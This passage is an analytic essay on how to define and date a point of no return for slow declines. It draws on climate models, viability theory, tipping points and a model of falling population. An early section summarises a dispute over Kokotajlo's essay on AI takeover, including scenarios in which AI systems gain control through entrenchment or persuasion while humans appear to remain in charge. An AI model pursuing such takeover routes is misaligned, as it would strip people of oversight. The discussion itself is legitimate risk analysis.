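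Some philosophers think the boundary of a vague term moves. On Delia Graff Fara's version of the epistemic theory, it shifts with the speaker's interests, so it is never where the speaker is currently looking. A point of no return would then fall at different times for a government planning next year's budget and for a foundation planning the next century. Jason Stanley doubts that vague words work this way, but the idea fits a technical term whose users have different purposes.

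Diana Raffman considers a person who judges the cases one after another and at some point changes her answer. According to Raffman, the person then also becomes disposed to change her answer about the cases just before that point, so she never sees a boundary between two neighbouring cases. Critics object that this explains only the psychology of the argument, but for slow declines the psychology is interesting in itself. If Raffman is right, people who ask every year whether there is still time would never report being at the point of no return, even if they passed through it. They might say yes for decades, and then conclude both that it is too late and that it was already too late the year before.

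None of these theories supports either version of the sorites argument, and none determines how long the borderline period lasts. That depends on the facts of the particular case. The period might be a few days for an asteroid on its way to Earth and several centuries for a slow decline.

### The dispute over Kokotajlo's essay

A similar dispute arose over *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo 2020). The essay argues that people who want to prevent AI systems from taking control of the world should plan around the date when they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, rather than the later date of the takeover. Kokotajlo is concerned with careers, because someone who spends years earning credentials may finish before any takeover and still be too late to help.

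He gives three examples of how this could happen:

- A developer has built a superhuman system and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals. Others are about to build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weaker systems have become part of the economy, and they make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development.
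- AI tools for persuasion have made public debate so factional that governments and developers will not take the risk seriously, or the people concerned about it have themselves stopped reasoning well together.

In all of these cases, an observer would still see humans in charge. Kokotajlo cites Ord, who likewise dates a delayed catastrophe to the time when people could still act. Kokotajlo adds that people's influence may disappear gradually over several years, and that this may have already begun.

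In a comment on the essay, a critic objected that the point of no return depends on somebody's plans, and that Kokotajlo wrongly treats it as a feature of the world. The critic gave the example of a falling ball, where we cannot say when it becomes too late to stop the ball until we know what we have to stop it with. If a net holds only below a certain force, we can calculate the last moment at which it would work, and a stronger net would give a later moment. So it makes no sense to find the point of no return first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

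The critic also doubted that any such point could be found in practice. Influence over history is complicated, so it would be surprising if it were all lost in a single event. Someone who is pessimistic about AI should think that most of it has already been lost. Some was lost with the founding of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. Some was lost in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem, and some in antiquity, when the Greeks failed to discover natural selection. The loss of the ability to prevent a takeover would therefore have no definite date, even though the takeover itself would.

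Another participant defended the essay as a simplified model meant to distinguish the point when we can no longer prevent something from the point when it happens. For example, it becomes too late to deflect an asteroid some time before it hits. A plan that ignores this difference will fail, even if nobody can date the earlier point exactly. The critic replied that they probably had no substantive disagreement, but that an author who uses a simplified model should say so. Kokotajlo offered to add such a label if the essay advanced in the website's annual review, though he thought most readers had already understood.

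The same defender pointed out that if "could" is read broadly enough, there is almost no point of no return, because somebody could always happen to type the code for a safe and powerful AI. This argument reaches the same conclusion as the optimistic version of the sorites. The critic's list of missed opportunities tends towards the opposite conclusion, that people lost nearly everything long ago. Either extreme can be defended when nobody has specified which actions count as feasible, and for whom.

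Kokotajlo replied to the claim that most of the loss is in the past by saying that he measures loss against the influence people have now. Even if they had far more influence five years ago, the point of no return is when they lose most of what is left. This is a good answer for somebody deciding what to do, since her choice can't change past losses. It also blocks the pessimistic conclusion that nothing is left to lose.

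But a baseline that moves with the present causes a different problem. Suppose people's influence falls by 2 percent a year, and the point of no return comes when they have lost 90 percent of the influence they have today. That point is 114 years away. If they reset the baseline to their current influence fifty years later, the point will still be 114 years away, as it will be at every later reset while the decline continues. They could lose almost all their influence without ever reaching the point of no return. To date the loss, they would have to choose one baseline and keep it.

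The answer also depends on whose influence counts, so a claim that it is too late needs to state who it is too late for. If the people worried about AI fall out with each other and become ineffective, as in Kokotajlo's last example, they may have passed their point of no return, but humanity might not have, because governments or the public could still act.

The critic was therefore right that the date depends on the actor and the available actions, but that does not make it a matter of opinion. Given a particular net, it is a physical fact when the ball becomes unstoppable, as the critic agrees. Approximate dates can also be compared. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a related essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo asks whether AI will bring a point of no return before it makes the world economy grow faster. The answer could be clear even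 if each event took several years, as long as the gap between them was longer.

The case is harder when influence can return. *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* describes a "soft" point, at which people could still turn off powerful AI systems in principle but there is no longer enough geopolitical will to do it. A commenter finds the idea useful as a first approximation but asks how this can be a point of no return if political will comes and goes. If will can revive, its absence in one year does little to show that the point has passed. There may still be a last year with enough will, but nobody could recognise it at the time without knowing that no revival would follow.

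### Counting losses without a threshold

If thresholds cause this much trouble, one response is to stop using them. We could measure how much expected value a decline has destroyed instead of asking whether it has become an existential catastrophe. A loss of 60 percent would be worse than a loss of 40 percent, and we wouldn't need a special name for either.

This would change some priorities. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In work published since 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought have argued for giving this rule less weight. They point out that it suits a world in which nearly every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If many futures lie in between, turning a mediocre one into a good one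 may matter as much as preventing a catastrophe.

Suppose that the best future is worth 100, and that an existential catastrophe is any permanent outcome worth less than 10. One policy would raise a declining society's final value from 9 to 11. Another would raise a different society's final value from 20 to 60. The maxipok rule favours the first policy because only that policy prevents an existential catastrophe, but the second does twenty times as much good, so the graded measure is clearly better here.

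The graded measure also removes the difficulty of choosing which period to compare, since the total loss after a century is the same however we divide the century. Because the measure records a small loss for each year, nobody can use it to argue that many small losses add up to nothing.

The main drawback of a graded scale is that it needs much more exact values than a threshold does. People who agree that a permanent tyranny would lose nearly everything may still disagree about whether a comfortable plateau is worth 20 or 60. A threshold lets them cooperate without settling this, as long as the worst cases are clearly below it.

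The choice between a graded measure and a threshold matters more if futures of middling value can last. If such lasting futures are common, a threshold will miss much of the value at stake. A slow decline seems to make them likely, since it could stop at any level. But if Bostrom is right that long plateaus are hard to sustain, most declines will eventually end near one extreme or the other, and the two measures will usually agree.

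A graded measure of loss cannot replace the point of no return. A society that has a remedy but will probably never agree to use it may have lost as much expected value as one that is permanently stuck. Yet it is too late only for the stuck society, because campaigners in the other could still gain a great deal by persuading people to adopt the remedy. The difference depends on what people can still do and when they will no longer be able to do it.

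Irreversibility can also be graded, by measuring how much feasible actions could still improve the future at each moment. Often this amount will shrink gradually, and the "point" of no return will just be a convenient name for the stage when little is left. But if the amount collapses suddenly, as it does when the last seed dies, a graded measure will show a sudden drop. Whether a particular decline includes such a drop depends on its causes, so an argument about heaps can't rule one out.

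The sorites objection refutes the claims that every irreversible decline must have an identifiable last day and that nearly everything is lost on that day. It also makes a statement such as "civilization passed the point of no return in 1950" look falsely precise. It doesn't refute a statement that gives a range of dates and specifies the actor, the actions and the acceptable probability of recovery. It also doesn't show that a society can safely wait just because no single day of waiting seems to matter.

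## How a point of no return is defined and calculated

A claim that it is too late to reverse a decline has to specify who could act, what they could do and how likely they would have to be to succeed. If it also specifies what would count as recovery and how the declining system behaves, we can calculate a date from it. The calculation has four inputs:

- K is the set of acceptable states. Recovery means getting back into K and staying there.
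- The model describes how the state of the system, x, changes over time, both when people leave it alone and when they intervene.
- U(t) is the set of feasible actions, meaning the courses of action that a stated actor could in fact carry out from time t.
- β is the required probability of success.

The point of no return is the last time t for which

max<sub>u in U(t)</sub> P(recovery | x(t), u) ≥ β

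To apply the formula, we use the model to find the probability of recovery if the actor adopts each feasible course of action u at time t, then check whether the highest of these probabilities is at least β. The formula does not account for how likely the actor is to adopt the best action, but it does include actions that become possible later. If the chance of recovery falls below β and a later invention raises it to β or above, the first drop was not the point of no return, and anyone who considered only the actions available then would have given up too soon.

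The choice of K alone can move the date by centuries. Arepo (2022) points out in the online essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* that writers on collapse use "recovery" for anything from regaining industry to building a space programme that could settle other worlds. Survivors who can still make steam engines may have plenty of time to regain industry but be far too late to build such a space programme.

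### Viability theory

The mathematics for such calculations comes largely from viability theory, which studies how to keep a changing system within limits. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, trace it to a 1976 attempt to translate the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into mathematical notation:

x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)) and x(t) ∈ K

Here x′(t) is the direction and speed at which the state is changing. F(x) is the set of possible directions from state x, where an ordinary equation of motion would allow only one, so the same present can lead to many futures. This is the "chance", and the "necessity" is the requirement that the state remain in K. If an actor can influence the system, F(x) contains one direction for each action the actor could take.

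The central concept is the viability kernel, which contains every state in K from which at least one course of action keeps the system in K forever. Suppose a car is heading for a cliff at 30 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs 75 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the edge, the car is still on solid ground, which is an acceptable state, but it is outside the viability kernel because nothing the driver can do will stop it from going over. If the brakes were 50% stronger, the car could stop in 50 metres, and the same position and speed would be inside the kernel.

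Whether a society that has already left K can recover depends on a capture basin, the set of states from which some course of action reaches a given target in a finite time. Getting back into K isn't enough for recovery, because the society might be unable to stay there. The target must be the viability kernel of K, from which some course of action keeps the society in K. If chance plays no part, the point of no return is the moment when the society leaves the capture basin of that kernel.

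If chance affects the outcome, we can either prepare for the worst case or work with probabilities. The worst-case approach requires a course of action that succeeds whatever happens, which is usually far too strict for a civilization. The probabilistic approach relaxes this by requiring success only with a probability of at least β, where β is below 1.

Computers can estimate a viability kernel by dividing the possible states into a grid. They discard every cell of K from which all actions lead out of K, then every cell from which all actions lead out of K or to a discarded cell, and repeat this until no more cells can be discarded. This works for systems with two or three variables, but the grid soon becomes too large as variables are added. With 100 steps per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells and ten need 10<sup>20</sup>.

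### Several points of no return in one decline

There are different degrees of being too late. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, classify them by comparing humanity to people in a boat on a river. Some parts of the river are sunny (desirable) and others dark (undesirable). The boat drifts with the current unless the people row, and in some places the current is too strong to row against. Rowing stands for any deliberate influence on the system, which the paper calls management. The classification divides all possible states into five regions:

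| Region | What people there can still achieve |
|---|---|
| Upstream | They can reach a state that stays desirable without further management. |
| Downstream | They can reach a state that stays desirable, but only if they keep managing it. |
| Eddies | They can return to desirable states again and again, but can never stay in them. |
| Abysses | They cannot avoid eventually ending up in undesirable states for good. |
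| Trenches | They can never reach a desirable state again. |

Movement between these regions goes only down the table, because people in an eddy who could get back upstream would by definition already count as upstream. This order holds only for a fixed set of management options, because a new technology can turn a downstream state into an upstream one without anything else changing.

Crossing each boundary means permanently losing something different. People who leave the upstream region lose the chance of a world that needs no continual management, but they may still live well forever. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a "machine world", in which humanity controls nature in minute detail and can never stop, because it has changed the ecosystem irreversibly. Whether that is an existential catastrophe depends on how valuable such a world would be. A permanent trench is a much clearer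 case of existential catastrophe, if the undesirable states are bad enough.

The abysses matter most for a slow decline because part of an abyss is sunny, meaning that people there still live in desirable conditions, although nothing they can do will prevent a permanent loss later. In one of the paper's models, a clean and a dirty technology make the same product, such as electricity, and each becomes cheaper as producers gain experience with it. Without intervention, the technology with more past production takes over the market. A government can halve one of the factors in the clean technology's cost by subsidising it. If the dirty technology is only moderately ahead, the subsidy lets the clean one take over instead. If the dirty technology is too far ahead, the subsidy fails, so the economy can pass the point of no return while its use of the dirty technology is still below the limit.

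Another model, devised to explain the rise and fall of Easter Island's population, shows how the strength of management can determine whether a decline is reversible. People harvest a forest that grows back at a limited rate, and in one version, management can raise the harvest rate to avoid famine. If management can double the rate, the population can keep returning to a desirable state, though it can never stay in one. If management can raise the rate by only 40 percent, the population eventually becomes unable to return. The paper's models are simple illustrations, so these results are not evidence of what happened on the real island.

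Sometimes people can keep conditions desirable only through constant effort, but could reach lasting safety by passing through an undesirable period. Heitzig and colleagues call this the lake dilemma. A possible example is a rapid change to carbon-free energy that temporarily makes poorer countries worse off. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) adds that people can sometimes postpone this choice forever and sometimes face a fixed deadline. A society that refuses any temporary loss may miss the deadline and lose its chance of lasting safety. A definition of recovery should therefore allow some time outside K.

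### Two calculations for the climate

Climate scientists have calculated dates in this way. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) defines the point of no return as the first year in which even the fastest allowed cut in greenhouse gases comes too late. The definition above uses the last year in which action would still work, so the two dates differ by at most a year. "Too late" can mean that the climate will spend more than a set number of years outside the acceptable region, or that it will be outside that region in 2100.

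Their main climate model has around 100,000 variables, far too many for a grid. They therefore used 200 simulations in which carbon dioxide in the air suddenly doubles to work out how temperature responds over the following years. By adding up these responses, they could estimate the average temperature and its spread for any future path of carbon dioxide without running the model again. They required at least a 90 percent chance that warming in 2100 would be below 2°C.

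The date depended heavily on what the paper assumed people could control. In one middling scenario, the point of no return came in 2055 if people could set the concentration of greenhouse gases directly, but in 2026 if they could control only emissions, which is more realistic. The paper attributes most of this difference to the delay between cutting emissions and lowering the concentration. It warns against attaching much importance to the precise years, because the climate model is highly idealised. The comparison shows that a calculation for a slow decline can be decades too optimistic if it treats a result people want as an action they can take.

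A follow-up by Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), *The point of no return for climate action*, used the results of a few dozen runs of larger climate models. It assumed that emissions would grow by 1 percent a year until governments acted. From then on, the share of renewable energy would rise from 14 percent by a fixed number of percentage points each year, and the captured share of fossil emissions would rise at the same pace. Renewable energy would reach 100 percent after 43 years at 2 points a year, or after about 17 years at 5 points.

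With the slower policy, 2035 was the latest starting year that gave a 67 percent chance of staying below 2°C in 2100. The following table shows how this date changes with the speed of action and the required probability:

| Policy once action starts | 50% chance | 67% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| 5 points a year | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
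| Complete change at once | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

The dates range from 2022 to 2056, even though the climate model is the same throughout. If governments can act faster, the date moves ten years later, but if they want a 90 percent chance instead of 67 percent, it moves nine years earlier. If people could also remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century, the date of 2035 would move to 2042. An earlier study by Stocker, which Aengenheyster and colleagues cite, found that the 2°C target would be out of reach after 2017. That study assumed that emissions would fall by 5 percent a year once action began, and it did not take chance into account.

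The temperature target matters even more. To have a 67 percent chance of meeting the 1.5°C target, the slower policy had to begin in 2018, and no starting date gave it a 90 percent chance.

The chance of staying below 2°C falls gradually after each of these dates. If governments start the slower policy in 2040, five years after the 67 percent date, the chance is still 47 percent. Having passed the point of no return would therefore be no reason to give up in 2036, since it would mean only that the chance had fallen below 67 percent.

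These figures illustrate a method and are not a current forecast. The arrival of 2022 and 2026 doesn't by itself show that a 95 or 90 percent chance has gone, because the calculation started from 2015 and assumed how emissions would grow. An up-to-date answer would need to use what countries have actually emitted and built since then. Aengenheyster and colleagues also thought their dates might be slightly too late, because they treated gases other than carbon dioxide only roughly and allowed temperatures to exceed the target temporarily before 2100. They acknowledge that the choice of 2100 is arbitrary, since a climate that meets the target that year may keep warming afterwards.

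A related quantity, the carbon budget, is the amount of carbon that people can still emit without missing the target. For a 67 percent chance of staying below 2°C, the paper put it at 424 billion tonnes from 2015 on. Unlike the budget, the point of no return depends on how fast people can cut emissions, because a country that needs 43 years to stop emitting has to start long before its budget runs out. In other declines too, a society may have enough coal, soil or skilled people left for a recovery but too little time to use them.

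### Tipping points, hysteresis and overshoot

In the climate calculation, the chance of success falls smoothly, but other systems can change abruptly. A tipping point is a level of pressure beyond which a system moves by itself to a different state. If the system has hysteresis, returning the pressure to its old level doesn't restore the old state.

A simple model of grazing land, invented for this report, shows both. Plants hold the soil in place and the soil feeds the plants, so green land tends to stay green and bare land tends to stay bare. Let x be the condition of the land, positive if it is mostly green and negative if it is mostly bare, and let G be the amount of grazing:

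dx/dt = 3x − x³ − (G − 3)

When G is 3, the land can settle in a green state at x = 1.73 or a bare state at x = −1.73. The dividing line is x = 0. Land that starts above it moves to the green state, and land that starts below it moves to the bare state.

Suppose herders slowly increase their flocks. As G rises from 3 to 5, the green state worsens only from x = 1.73 to x = 1. The tipping point is G = 5. Just above it, the green state no longer exists, and the land slides to a bare state near x = −2. If the herders then reduce G to 3, the land stays bare, at x = −1.73. It turns green again only if they reduce G below 1, where the bare state no longer exists.

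| Amount of grazing, G | Where the land can settle |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Green only |
| Between 1 and 5 | Green or bare, depending on its history |
| Above 5 | Bare only |

The point of no return depends on how far the herders can reduce G, so it is not the same as the tipping point at G = 5. If they can remove nearly all their animals, they can always restore the land, and there is no point of no return. If they can't reduce G below 3, they still have some time to act after crossing the tipping point, because the land takes time to degrade.

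Suppose the unit of time is a century and the herders suddenly raise G from 3 to 6. The land then takes about 115 years to fall from x = 1.73 to the dividing line at 0. If the herders return to G = 3 at any time before then, the land recovers by itself, even though G was past the tipping point the whole time. If they raise G to 8 instead, they have only about 48 years. If they raise it to 6 but can later reduce it only to 4, they have about 101 years, because at G = 4 the dividing line is at x = 0.35, which the land reaches sooner.

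A temporary overshoot of a tipping point is therefore reversible if it is small or short enough relative to how fast the system changes. Slow systems allow more time than fast ones. But an overshoot can also be hard to notice. In the example, the land passes x = 1 after roughly half a century and looks only somewhat worse than before, although it would eventually become bare if grazing stayed the same.

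The point of no return also depends on how quickly people can reduce the pressure. The example assumed that the herders could shrink their flocks at once. If they needed 30 years, they would have to begin well before the land neared the dividing line. Heitzig and colleagues analyse a more complicated system, in which people can change the pressure only at a limited speed. They find the last position from which people can still turn around without entering undesirable states, which is a point of no return in the sense used here.

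The possibility of tipping tends to make the point of no return come earlier. Van Zalinge and colleagues compared two versions of a very simple climate model, one with tipping points and one without. They allowed the climate to be too warm for at most 20 years and required a 90 percent chance of success. Including tipping points moved the date from 2095 to 2088 under moderate emissions, and from 2060 to 2056 under very high emissions. With tipping points, the climate left the acceptable region at a lower greenhouse gas concentration because a much warmer state was nearby.

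The length of the permitted overshoot made a larger difference. In the moderate scenario with tipping points, the date was 2071 if no time outside the acceptable region was allowed, 2088 if 20 years were allowed and 2116 if 50 were. These years come from a model that is too simple to predict the real climate. The method for more detailed models adds up responses to small disturbances, so it may miss an abrupt change that only a large disturbance would cause. Its dates for 2°C might therefore be too late if a tipping point lies below that temperature.

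### When a decline is permanent

A calculation that ends in 2100 can show that a society will miss a target, but not that the loss is permanent, because the society might still recover in 2300 or after 10,000 years. To judge permanence, we need to know the chance that it ever recovers.

The simplest model uses the recovery rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a declined civilization recovers, given that it has not yet done so. Let r be the chance that it recovers in any one century, and e the chance that it goes extinct in that century. Suppose that both stay the same forever, and that r already assumes the best feasible action. Let P be the probability that the civilization eventually recovers. In the first century, it recovers with probability r. With probability 1 − r − e, it neither recovers nor goes extinct, and it then faces exactly the same prospects as before. So

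P = r + (1 − r − e)P, which gives P = r/(r + e)

If r is 1 percent and e is 0.1 percent, P is about 91 percent. The civilization is very likely to recover, even though its chance of recovering in any given century is only 1 percent and the average wait for one outcome or the other is about 9,000 years.

P depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A civilization with a recovery rate of once per million years still has a 91 percent chance of recovering if its extinction rate is a tenth of that. If the extinction rate is ten times the recovery rate, the chance is only 9 percent. This makes precise Bostrom's argument that a permanent collapse needs an explanation, and slow recovery alone doesn't provide one.

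With constant rates, there is no point of no return, because the chance of eventual recovery does not depend on how long the decline has lasted. It is 91 percent at the start and still 91 percent after 50,000 years. If the required probability β is 90 percent, it is therefore never too late, and if β is 95 percent, it is too late from the start.

The result is very different if recovery becomes harder. Suppose the recovery rate is 10 percent in the first century, 5 percent in the second, 2.5 percent in the third, and so on, halving each time. The chance of never recovering, even without any risk of extinction, is

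0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

The chance of ever recovering is therefore only about 19 percent, although the recovery rate starts at ten times the level in the first example and never reaches zero. If a civilization has not recovered after one century, its chance of ever doing so is slightly under 10 percent. After two centuries the chance is about 5 percent, and after four it is only a little over 1 percent. So there is now a point of no return, which comes towards the end of the first century if β is 10 percent.

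If a civilization doesn't go extinct, its decline can be permanent only if the recovery rate falls fast enough that the rates for all future centuries add up to a finite total. Suppose the rate is 10 percent in the first century, then half the first century's rate in the second, a third of it in the third, a quarter of it in the fourth, and so on. The rates fall towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. Without extinction, recovery is then certain eventually, though the civilization would need about 53,000 years to have an even chance. If the rate instead halves every century, the total is 20 percent, which is why the chance of recovery is so low.

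A cause of decline that makes recovery equally hard in every century, such as a harsh climate, lowers r but doesn't by itself make the decline permanent. A self-reinforcing process, which is a form of lock-in, could make it permanent, for instance if each generation of people who know how to rebuild leaves fewer students than the last.

The formula treats recovery as final, but a recovered civilization might decline again. Arepo makes this objection to research on collapse, because researchers tend to study whether survivors could rebuild industry and not whether their descendants would go on to settle space, possibly after several more collapses. Suppose a declined civilization has a 91 percent chance of recovering each time, but a recovered one has only a 10 percent chance of reaching lasting safety before it declines again. Because the 9 percent risk of extinction recurs with each decline,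 the declined civilization's chance of ever reaching safety is only about 50 percent.

With constant rates, every civilization in decline eventually either recovers or goes extinct. Arepo argues on similar grounds that "permanent" stagnation is really premature extinction, citing Ord's remark that a seemingly unrecoverable dystopia must end eventually, and that the odds of humanity going extinct or collapsing rather than fulfilling its potential will then be much higher than before. If a civilization confined to Earth dies out much sooner than one that spreads through space, nearly all the loss comes from the early end and very little from the poor quality of life before it.

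This is right about how most such histories end, but the conclusion about value depends on what humanity could otherwise have achieved. If it could have settled other worlds, a society that stagnates on Earth for a billion years still ends early. If it could never have left Earth, a stagnant society that lasts as long as the planet is habitable doesn't end early, and any loss of value must come from how people live in the meantime. Arepo also allows an exception for a totalitarian government that rules the universe until its last usable energy runs out, but treats that as a question of the future's quality, not its length, and would prefer to keep the two questions apart.

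Describing the loss as extinction also dates it too late, as in the supervolcano example. If the rates keep halving, the last survivors might die after a million years, although their chance of recovery fell below 1 percent within five centuries.

Arepo also doubts that we need a category of unrecoverable states. Every setback changes the chance of reaching the best futures by some amount, and on some assumptions that chance is already low, so a probabilistic definition might class the present as unrecoverable. This follows if recovery means reaching the best possible future, but not necessarily if it means returning to prospects as good as those before the decline, because a civilization that has not declined has nothing to recover from.

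The two models also imply different priorities. With constant rates of 1 percent for recovery and 0.1 percent for extinction, halving the risk of extinction raises the chance of eventual recovery from 91 to 95 percent, and as long as people survive, their descendants' chances of recovery stay the same. If the recovery rate instead halves every century, even eliminating the risk of extinction can't raise the chance above 19 percent. People in that position would do better to slow the fall in the recovery rate. If it halved every two centuries, staying at 10 percent for two centuries, then at 5 percent for two, and so on, the chance of recovery would rise to about 34 percent.

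## Falling population as a worked case

In most large countries, women now have fewer than two children on average. If fertility settled below two worldwide, each generation would be smaller than the last, though people might still live well. The economist Charles Jones (2022) models this decline in *The End of Economic Growth?* and finds that a society can wait too long to change course. His equations are explicit, so we can calculate how long a society can wait and see which assumptions the answer depends on.

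### Why growth stops when population shrinks

In Jones's model, people produce ideas and ideas raise living standards. An idea differs from a barrel of oil in that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, so a single discovery can raise everybody's income. A larger population makes more discoveries. The simplest version of the model has three equations:

Y = A<sup>σ</sup>N

growth rate of A = αN<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>

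N = N<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−ηt</sup>

- Y is total output, A is the stock of knowledge and N is the population, which starts at N<sub>0</sub>.
- σ is the strength of the effect of knowledge on output. Jones sets it to 1, so income per person is proportional to knowledge.
- λ is below 1 if people duplicate one another's discoveries.
- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates.
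- η is the rate at which the population shrinks, and α is a constant.

To find out where knowledge ends up, multiply the second equation by A<sup>β</sup> and add up both sides from time 0 to time t. If g<sub>0</sub> is the initial growth rate of knowledge, the result is

A(t) = A<sub>0</sub>[1 + (βg<sub>0</sub>/(λη))(1 − e<sup>−ληt</sup>)]<sup>1/β</sup>

The term e<sup>−ληt</sup> shrinks towards zero, so knowledge approaches a ceiling:

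A* = A<sub>0</sub>(1 + βg<sub>0</sub>/(λη))<sup>1/β</sup>

In what Jones calls the Empty Planet result, knowledge and income level off while the population shrinks towards zero. People go on having ideas forever, but there are fewer people each year, and all their future efforts add up to a finite total, much as a recovery rate that halves every century does.

Suppose β is 3, λ is 1, and g<sub>0</sub> and η are both 1 percent a year. The ceiling is then the cube root of 4, or about 1.59, so knowledge rises by 59 percent in all. Half of that gain comes in the first 49 years. Jones gives 85 to 133 years for the halfway point in his examples, but his formula yields those figures when the population shrinks by half a percent a year. With β at 2 and λ at 0.75, which fit the same evidence on research productivity, the total gain is about 91 percent. With λ at 1, it would be only about 170 percent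 even if ideas never became harder to find.

Living standards do not fall in this model, although Jones notes that they would if knowledge also decayed. Growth stops because the population keeps shrinking, not because it is small. A constant population of any size would keep adding to knowledge without limit, though ever more slowly.

### How long a society can wait

In the model in the second half of the paper, people choose how many children to have by dividing their time between work and raising children. They value their descendants but ignore the chance that their children will have ideas that benefit strangers, so they have fewer children than would be best for everyone together. Jones compares their choices with those of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who maximises the welfare of a representative family line and takes those ideas into account. He sets the parameters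 so that the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year without intervention, then examines what happens if society adopts the planner's policy at different times.

The answer depends on one quantity:

x = A<sup>β</sup>/N<sup>λ</sup>

Jones loosely calls x "knowledge per person." In this version α is 1, so the growth rate of knowledge is 1/x. When x is 100, for example, knowledge grows by 1 percent a year. If society adopts the best policy while x is below about 1,020, population eventually grows by 1.16 percent a year and income per person by 0.43 percent, and both keep growing forever. If x is already above that level, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

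The planner wants more children because people value them and because they will have ideas. When knowledge is already vast relative to the population, another generation adds proportionally little to it, so the second reason weakens. The planner then wants about as many children as parents do, and the population shrinks. This raises knowledge relative to population (x) and weakens the second reason further, which makes the decline a form of lock-in.

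Jones does not say how many years the boundary is away, but his equations imply it. Each year x changes by β − λnx, where n is the population growth rate. If n is −0.5 percent and knowledge initially grows by 1 percent a year, x takes about 240 years to rise from 100 to 1,020. It takes about 260 years if knowledge initially grows by 2 percent a year, and about 135 if it grows by only a quarter of a percent. The table follows the 1 percent case, with population and income per person both starting at 100:

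| Years of delay | Population | Income per person | Growth of knowledge per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00% |
| 50 | 78 | 138 | 0.43% |
| 100 | 61 | 163 | 0.26% |
| 150 | 47 | 182 | 0.17% |
| 200 | 37 | 195 | 0.12% |
| 240 | 30 | 204 | 0.10% |
| 300 | 22 | 215 | 0.07% |

People who lived through year 240 would notice nothing unusual. They would be twice as rich as their ancestors at the start and still getting slightly richer. Knowledge growth would slow from 0.104 percent a year in year 230 to 0.093 percent in year 250, a difference too small to detect in real economic statistics. The planner's best policy would also be almost the same on either side of the boundary, at first letting the population grow by about a quarter of a percent a year. The planner doesn't choose a shrinking population until x reaches about 1,600.

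### Too late for whom

Beyond this boundary, a return to growth is still feasible but is no longer the planner's best choice, so the boundary is not quite a point of no return. At an x of 1,600, population growth of 0.17 percent a year would stop x from rising, and faster growth would bring it down. If adults in the model did nothing but raise children, the population could grow by 3.8 percent a year.

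The planner gives up because the sacrifices come long before the benefits. Adults in the growing economy spend 46 percent of their time on children, compared with 12.5 percent in the shrinking one, so they have nearly 40 percent less time for work. The extra ideas arrive over centuries, and the planner discounts the future at 1.1 percent a year, so a benefit's value halves with every 62 years of delay.

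A small change in what the planner values can therefore remove the boundary. By Jones's formulas, a planner with a discount rate below about 0.98 percent would choose a growing population at every level of x, so it would never be too late. Giving descendants about 13 percent more weight has the same effect. The boundary also disappears, but with the opposite result, in a variant where Jones assumes that extra consumption loses its value faster as people grow richer. The Empty Planet is then the planner's only long-run outcome, however early the policy begins. So the figure of 240 years is much less reliable than the mechanism behind it.

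Whether the decline can be reversed also depends on what counts as recovery. If it is enough to stop the decline, people can do so at any time by returning to replacement fertility, the level at which each generation replaces the last. In the model this takes about 23 percent of their time, and income then grows without limit, though slowly. But replacement fertility doesn't restore the lost population. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) shows that the timing of the rise in fertility permanently affects the size at which world population might settle. If population falls by 0.5 percent a year, each century of delay makes the eventual stable population 39 percent smaller.

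All of this assumes that someone can choose the birth rate. If governments cannot raise it, the planner's policy isn't feasible at any date, and recovery depends on whether people change their behaviour for other reasons.

### Whether low fertility reverses

The evidence so far is discouraging, though it covers a short time. Annual birth rates can mislead, because they drop when women postpone having children and rise when the postponed births arrive. The better measure is cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in the same year have over their lives. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, found 27 countries with good records where this average had fallen below 1.9 for women born since 1950, and it had not risen above 2 again in any of them.

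Annual rates look only slightly better. According to *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950-2021, with forecasts to 2100*, in 47 places fertility reached a low below replacement and then rose in at least one later year, but it got back above replacement in only three of them. The study forecasts a world average of 1.59 births per woman in 2100, with a range of 1.25 to 1.96. For the United States, the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College (2026) reports that recent cohorts have had fewer children than earlier ones had at the same ages, and that the growing gap is so large that it is hard to imagine them catching up.

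Policy has made little difference to fertility. Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland each spend about twice the share of national income on family benefits that the United States does. Yet in 2019 the fertility rate was 1.70 in Sweden, Denmark and the United States, 1.53 in Norway and 1.35 in Finland. In a newer review, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), Geruso and Spears explain that payments and other incentives can change annual fertility rates considerably without much changing how many children women have over their lifetimes. They conclude that persistent low fertility is likely but not certain.

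The lack of a reversal in 27 countries is weaker evidence than it sounds, because these countries went through similar social changes in the same few decades and are closer to one long observation than to 27 separate ones. Women born in 1950 had finished having children by the 1990s, so the record of low cohort fertility covers little more than a generation, while Jones's calibration allows about eight. The record can show that fertility does not rebound quickly, but it can't rule out a rebound within 200 years.

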